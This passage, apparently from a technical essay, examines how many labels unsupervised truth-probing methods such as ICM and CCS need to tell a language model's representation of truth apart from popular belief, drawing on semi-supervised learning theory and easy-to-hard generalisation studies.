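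Their theorems concern coherence combined with labels. With $N$ labelled questions, the accuracy of a set of answers on those questions differs from its overall accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability $1 - \delta$. For answers that take 100 bits to describe, 1,000 labels and $\delta = 0.05$, this is still 32 percentage points. They also prove that a certain guarantee on worst-case accuracy is strongest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. They see this as a reason to use a pretrained model, but stress that it doesn't prove coherence better than other methods in practice. That coherence alone can do the same job as coherence with labels is only a conjecture.

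Qiu and colleagues call the full pipeline semi-supervised because, although the search uses no labels, the model has already learned from a huge amount of human-written text. This helps explain ICM's success, but it also means the supervision comes from the same people whose mistakes the method should avoid.

### Would human errors score as well?

Qiu and colleagues argue that coherence won't simply lead to conspiracy theories, because these contradict most of what the model has read. They require the true answers to be more coherent than a typical set of answers drawn from the model. Otherwise, they acknowledge, the search may settle on coherent but false answers. This condition is hard to meet when a misconception is popular, because much of what the model has read agrees with it.

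One of their experiments seems more encouraging. GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately misleading solutions to hard maths problems, and a model with only 0.6 billion parameters judged them. The small model gave the misleading solutions higher probability when it read them one at a time, but the honest solutions gained more probability when it read them alongside others on the same topic. Reading related solutions together may help against lies, which tend to clash with related facts. It may help less against sincere misconceptions, because people have had years to fit them in with their other beliefs.

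In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrote its answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, each time with its other answers in view. The scientific answers took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as a "sacred invitation". The researchers chose the setup in which this effect was clearest, and the effect concerns style rather than accuracy. Still, it shows that seeking coherence can spread one persona to questions where it doesn't belong.

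In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) ran the closest test of coherent human views. They used ICM to infer how particular groups would answer survey questions, then gave the inferred answers to Llama 3.1 70B as worked examples. For American Democrats, Republicans and independents, the model predicted a group's majority answer 81.9% of the time with these examples and 81.0% with correctly labeled ones. For people in 13 countries, the figures were 71.7% and 71.2%.

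The labels' coherence mattered, not just their accuracy. When Mahbub and colleagues replaced the labels with equally accurate but less coherent ones, accuracy on both surveys fell by about eight points. ICM also helped significantly with Democrats and Republicans but not with independents, perhaps because an independent's opinion on one issue is harder to predict from their opinion on another.

The same procedure can produce coherent answers for either of two groups that disagree, depending on which one the prompt names, so a high score alone doesn't show that the answers are true. However, these answers are mostly opinions rather than factual errors, and the prompt asked for a particular group's view. When the prompt asks for the truth, the model may distinguish it from a group's views well enough for the procedure to work.

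ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA is some evidence that coherence across many answers does better, because the labels mostly didn't follow the common misconceptions that the questions target. But the consistency rule leaked information, and true answers in this dataset also tend to be longer and more hedged. Many of the misconceptions are also widely known to be false, so the model has probably read the corrections. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would score two complete sets of labels for the same questions, one correct and one following what most people believe, using misconceptions that few texts correct.

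## How much supervision do the classical results require?

Classical results rarely rely on unlabelled data alone. Unlabelled data narrow the set of plausible classifiers, and the learner uses labels to choose among those that remain. The number of labels needed depends on how many classifiers are left and how often they disagree, and can range from one to several thousand.

### One label, if the groups are right

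Castelli and Cover (1995), in *On the exponential value of labeled samples*, analysed the most favourable case, in which a learner has unlimited unlabelled examples and only one pair of class distributions could have produced them. The examples therefore determine the best boundary between the classes but not which class is on which side, so without labels the learner can only guess.

Let $R$ be the error of the best possible classifier. Given one labelled example, the learner can apply its label to everything on the same side of the boundary. With probability $1-R$ the example is on its proper side, and the learner's error is $R$. With probability $R$ the example is an exception, the names come out reversed, and the error is $1-R$. The expected error is therefore

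$$(1-R)R + R(1-R) = 2R(1-R)$$

If $R$ is 10%, one label reduces the error from 50% to 18%. Castelli and Cover prove that further labels then bring it towards $R$ exponentially fast. This happens because a majority vote over $m$ labels reverses the names only if at least half of the labelled examples are exceptions, which has probability at most $\left(2\sqrt{R(1-R)}\right)^m$, or $0.6^m$ when $R$ is 10%.

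The same arithmetic shows how much a few random labels help with choosing the sign of a probe. These are the expected accuracies in percent:

| Labels | Probe with 90% accuracy | Probe with 71% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 82 | 59 |
| 5 | 89 | 65 |
| 15 | 90 | 69 |

The last column uses the average accuracy of CCS in the 2022 experiments. One label isn't enough to determine the sign of a probe with that accuracy, but fifteen labels are nearly as good as knowing the sign.

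All this assumes that the learner has found the right two groups. Balcan and Blum object in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning* that such results essentially allow only one natural distinction in the data; activations contain many. If a probe has split the film reviews into Banana and Shed, using labels to name the two groups leaves the accuracy at 50%.

### More candidates need more labels

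Balcan and Blum's framework gives each classifier an unlabelled error rate, the share of examples on which it breaks a constraint that the correct classifier should satisfy. In co-training, this is the share of examples on which predictions from the two views differ. In low-density separation, it is the share that lie too close to the boundary. For paraphrase invariance, it would be the share of paraphrase pairs that get different answers. The classifiers with a low unlabelled error rate are the compatible hypotheses, and choosing among them requires labels.

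Suppose the correct classifier is one of those under consideration and never breaks the constraint. Let $N$ be the number of classifiers whose unlabelled error rate is at most $\epsilon$. Given enough unlabelled data, it is sufficient to label

$$m = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left[\ln N + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right]$$

random examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, any classifier that fits all the labels and satisfies the constraint on all the unlabelled examples then has an error of at most $\epsilon$.

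A classifier with an error above $\epsilon$ matches the labels of $m$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\epsilon m}$. The chance that any of $N$ such classifiers matches all $m$ labels is therefore at most $Ne^{-\epsilon m}$. Setting this bound to $\delta/2$ and solving for $m$ gives the formula. The other $\delta/2$ covers the chance that the unlabelled examples fail to exclude an incompatible classifier.

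With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, the formula gives:

| Compatible hypotheses | Labels |
|---|---|
| 2 | 88 |
| 4 | 102 |
| 1,024 | 213 |
| $2^{600}$ | 8,392 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 4 to 1,024 only about doubles the number of labels required. The last row is the CCS training set, where the negation constraint allows nearly every pattern of answers to 600 questions. The bound is then far more labels than there are questions, so the constraint does not reduce the number of labels needed.

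Truth may also break the constraint occasionally, for example because a model handles some negations badly. If this happens on a share $t$ of examples, a second version of the theorem requires keeping every classifier with an unlabelled error rate up to $t + 2\epsilon$. When $t$ is 10% and $\epsilon$ is 5%, this limit is 20%, which could leave many more rival classifiers.

However, counting classifiers can exaggerate the problem. Twenty probes that give the same answers to nearly every question are effectively one candidate. Balcan and Blum describe a procedure that first picks representatives. It takes the classifier with the lowest unlabelled error rate, discards all others that disagree with it on less than $3\epsilon$ of the unlabelled examples, and repeats this with the rest until no classifiers remain. The learner then uses labels to choose among the representatives. The number of labels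 needed now depends on the logarithm of the number of representatives, although the guarantee on the final error weakens to $6\epsilon$.

This procedure would suit the search for truth-like features that Collin Burns proposed. Measuring how often two probes disagree requires no labels, so researchers might narrow a long list of probes from different seeds and prompts to a few that differ in substance.

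### When one example is enough

Blum and Mitchell's co-training theorem needs a starting classifier that is slightly better than chance, but Balcan and Blum show that a single labelled example can be enough. As explained earlier, independent views leave only the correct classifier, its opposite and two constant classifiers, which are easy to spot. The correct classifier and its opposite disagree on every example, so any labelled example is enough to tell which is correct.

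For linear classifiers, Balcan and Blum turn this into a practical algorithm:

1. Pick a random direction and use it to classify one view.
2. Treat its answers as noisy labels and train a classifier on the other view, as in co-training.
3. Repeat this for many random directions.
4. Keep the classifier whose answers agree most across views, ignoring any that give nearly every example the same answer.
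5. Use the one label to choose between this classifier and its opposite.

A random direction can replace labels because half of all directions lie within 90 degrees of the true one, and these do slightly better than chance. If the cosine between an example and the true direction is 0.1 in absolute value, about 53% of these directions classify the example correctly. With enough attempts, one of the directions is good enough for co-training to improve.

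The result requires true independence, or at least expansion if computing time doesn't matter. Balcan and Blum warn that if independence is "more of a 'hope' than a belief", checking the final classifier takes about $1/\epsilon$ more labels, or around 100 for an error of 1%. Different models share mistakes, and views within one model share even more, so independence is at best a hope for truth probes. Training with fewer labels is then of limited use, because the user needs labels to check the classifier instead.

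### How many labels separate truth from belief?

Suppose an unlabelled method has produced $k$ candidate features, one of which is truth. If the candidates split evenly between "yes" and "no" on a question, labelling it with the correct answer eliminates half of them. If we can find such a question at each step, identifying truth takes about $\log_2 k$ labels, or three for eight candidates. If every question separates only one candidate from the rest, it can take $k-1$ labels.

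Real probes also make mistakes, which increases the number of labels needed. With two candidates left, one label is enough only if the truth feature is always right on the questions where the two disagree. If it is right on 80% of them, five labels identify the correct feature 94% of the time, and seven labels 97% of the time.

Finding the disputed questions requires no labels, because the user can run both probes on unlabelled text and compare their answers. If the user labels questions at random instead, most of the effort goes to questions on which the candidates agree. Let a human-belief feature differ from truth on a share $d$ of questions. It survives $n$ random, correct labels with probability $(1-d)^n$, so ruling it out with 95% confidence requires

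$$(1-d)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-d)}$$

For small $d$ this is about $3/d$:

| Share of questions on which belief is wrong | Random labels |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 14 |
| 0.02 | 149 |
| 0.002 | 1,497 |
| 0 | no number is enough |

A random distractor such as Banana corresponds to the first row, so five labels would rule it out. Ruling out belief takes about thirty times as many if people are wrong about one question in fifty. The number of labels needed depends less on how many rivals there are than on how often they are wrong. With $d = 0.02$, ruling out seven rivals takes at most 245 labels, and ruling out 1,023 takes at most 492.

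These figures assume that the labels are correct. If the labels record what people believe, the belief feature fits all of them, while the truth feature fails wherever people are wrong. At $d = 0.02$, 149 such labels have a 95% chance of wrongly ruling out the truth feature. Choosing the disputed questions makes this worse, because people get these questions wrong, so one label is enough to rule out the truth feature.

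Even very accurate labels can pick out the wrong feature. Suppose experts correct 40% of the popular mistakes and repeat the rest. With $d = 0.02$, their labels are 98.8% accurate. But on the disputed questions they agree with popular belief 60% of the time, so a large enough sample will favour belief over truth. Overall accuracy is therefore little guide to whether labels can distinguish truth from popular belief, which depends entirely on the disputed questions.

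### Where could separating labels come from?

Corrected misconceptions are the easiest examples to collect. On a set made up only of popular misconceptions, the belief feature is always wrong, so even one correct label can rule it out. But the model has probably read the corrections, in which case a feature for what experts now say would fit every label as well as truth does. One could train a model only on text from before a discovery and label claims using what people learned later, but that text may not contain enough information for the model to learn the truth.

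Forecasts that have since been settled avoid part of this problem, because nobody knew the answer when the training text ended. But people are usually uncertain about the future rather than confidently wrong, and outcomes are partly luck. Suppose a model internally gives each of many independent events a probability of 70%, human forecasters give 60%, and the model's figure is right. Each outcome then favours the model's figure by an average of

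$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.4} \approx 0.022$$

on a logarithmic scale. It takes about 139 outcomes to favour it by 20 to 1. Forecasts also don't cover claims about the past, or about questions that no future event will settle.

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, so the label for a formal statement doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The computer can also label a statement false by checking a proof of its negation. People seldom hold firm false beliefs about advanced theorems, so puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong may be better for testing whether a probe detects truth or common belief. In the Monty Hall problem, for example, most people wrongly think that switching doors makes no difference. A program could generate new puzzles like this, whose right answers appear in no text. These methods only cover questions that people can state formally, and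 somebody has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the English one. A probe that passes these tests may still fail on history or medicine if truth lies along a different direction there.

Researchers can also train errors into a model, as the quirky-model experiments did with Bob's mistakes. They then know the truth and the false belief for every question, and can make $d$ as large as they like. However, Bob's name marks his mistakes, and fine-tuning added them after pretraining. Training a small model from scratch on text that repeats an invented misconception would be closer to the real problem. Even then, large models might represent natural misconceptions differently.

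The classical bounds require labels for a random sample of the questions people most want answered, and none of these labels come from such a sample. Their usefulness depends on whether a probe that is right about the labelled questions is also right about the others.

### Combining easy labels with unlabelled data

Researchers usually hope that labels for easy questions will be enough. A summary of the stress tests by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues describes one version, which is to find candidate predictors on the hard questions without labels and then use easy labels to select the truthful one. This has the same structure as Balcan and Blum's procedure with representatives, except that the labels come from a different kind of question.

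Canavan and colleagues tested two methods along these lines. Their easy set was labelled comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than fifty". The first method trains one probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the unlabelled hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy comparisons.

Balcan and Blum give an example of how such sums can go wrong. Suppose the choice is between three kinds of classifier:

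| Classifier | Unlabelled error | Error on the labelled sample | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent but irrelevant | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Useful | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Overfitted | 0.6 | 0 | about 0.5 |

Suppose the combined score is the labelled error plus $\lambda$ times the unlabelled error. The three classifiers then score $0.5$, $0.1 + 0.5\lambda$ and $0.6\lambda$, where lower is better. The second classifier, which is the useful one, beats the first only if $\lambda$ is below 0.8 and beats the third only if $\lambda$ is above 1, so no value of $\lambda$ gives it the lowest score. Probes use smooth losses rather than error counts, so this doesn't prove that the combined probe must fail. But it shows that if the probe does fail, finding a better weight may not fix it.

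The second method is a version of the ensembles described earlier, built from either random directions or the top PCA directions. Here each probe's weight depends on how well it ranks the easy statements:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{(\text{AUROC}_i - 0.5)/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{(\text{AUROC}_j - 0.5)/0.1}}$$

A probe with a perfect AUROC on the easy statements gets 148 times the weight of one at chance. In an ensemble of 128 where all the others are at chance, it has 54% of the total weight, and the other 127 share the remaining 46%. Because the weights are never negative, a PCA direction that ranks the easy statements perfectly backwards would get almost no weight, even though reversing it would give a perfect AUROC. The sign of a PCA direction is arbitrary, so it would help to orient the directions before weighting them.

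Neither method was reliable. The combined-loss probe, like most methods, was not robust to political leaning or toxicity as distractors, and the PCA ensembles were robust only to political leaning. When nearly all the training sequences of computer commands were safe, using easy labels alone worked best with the larger Llama model, and adding unlabelled data made the results worse.

The choice of easy set may be partly to blame, because a probe can fit "larger than" statements from word order alone. *How High Is 0.6?* controls for this by training a second classifier on only the wording of the easy set and testing it on the harder one. Two such classifiers, trained on the wording of plain statements about cities and tested on negated ones, scored 0.35 and 0.47, so wording alone can't explain a probe that does well on that test. A more varied easy set might rule out more rival explanations,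 but Canavan and colleagues got similar results when they added other simple true-false datasets in preliminary experiments.

### Do easy questions teach a model about hard ones?

Evidence from outside truth probing is mixed. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ran the most systematic test. They ranked the questions in six benchmarks using the answers of thousands of language models. Their ranking assumes that a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

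$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

The researchers divided each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group and tested it on the other nine. The gains were largest on groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest tenth did well on nearby groups, but its performance fell quickly across the harder half. When the difference was large enough, fine-tuning sometimes made a model worse. The pattern was broadly similar in seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

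The training sets were small, however. A tenth of the grade-school maths benchmark is about 130 problems, and the smallest benchmark had only about 76 questions per group. Training made five passes over each set and could adjust all of the model's weights, so some of the failures may be overfitting. A linear probe has far fewer weights to adjust, so the result may not apply to one.

Earlier work reviewed by Kordi and colleagues found that models trained on easy data can do almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. Kordi and colleagues suspect that part of the disagreement arises because human measures of difficulty match difficulty for models poorly. For instance, the number of reasoning steps in a maths problem correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on one benchmark and −0.08 on another. This mismatch is somewhat encouraging for supervision, because if questions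 that people find easy include many that models find hard, reliable human labels may cover a wide range of difficulty for the model.

Probes face an extra problem because the truth of easy and hard claims can become readable at different layers. Poulis and colleagues could tell from early or middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B whether simple factual claims were true, but they needed later layers for equations and counting claims. Choosing the earliest layer that works for simple facts could therefore mean probing before the model has computed the harder answers.

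Some signals learned from few labels transfer to other datasets. *No Answer Needed* (2025) describes a linear probe that predicts from a question whether the model will answer it correctly. After training on trivia questions, the probe transferred better to other datasets than a more complex classifier that used only the question's text. It was still the best method on a harder task that required combining facts about medals, but its lead shrank to between 4 and 15 points. The probe measures how likely the model is to be right, which helps in deciding when to trust an answer, but it can't identify the correct answer when the model's own is wrong.

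The most favourable result comes from a setting with much stronger supervision. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and learns from a teacher model's feedback on them. Students trained only on grade-school problems finished within two points of those trained only on very hard ones, though a varied mixture usually did better than either. Difficulty hardly mattered, probably because the teacher already had the relevant skills. No such teacher is available for questions whose answers people don't know.

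Even perfect transfer from easy to hard questions would leave one rival explanation, that the probe follows popular belief instead of truth. People agree on the easy questions because they know the answers, so belief and truth coincide there and $d$ is zero. Like the human simulator described earlier, a probe that follows popular belief would fit every easy label. Adding corrected misconceptions and newly generated puzzles to the easy set would at least penalise such a probe during training, but none of the easy sets in these experiments were designed to do that.
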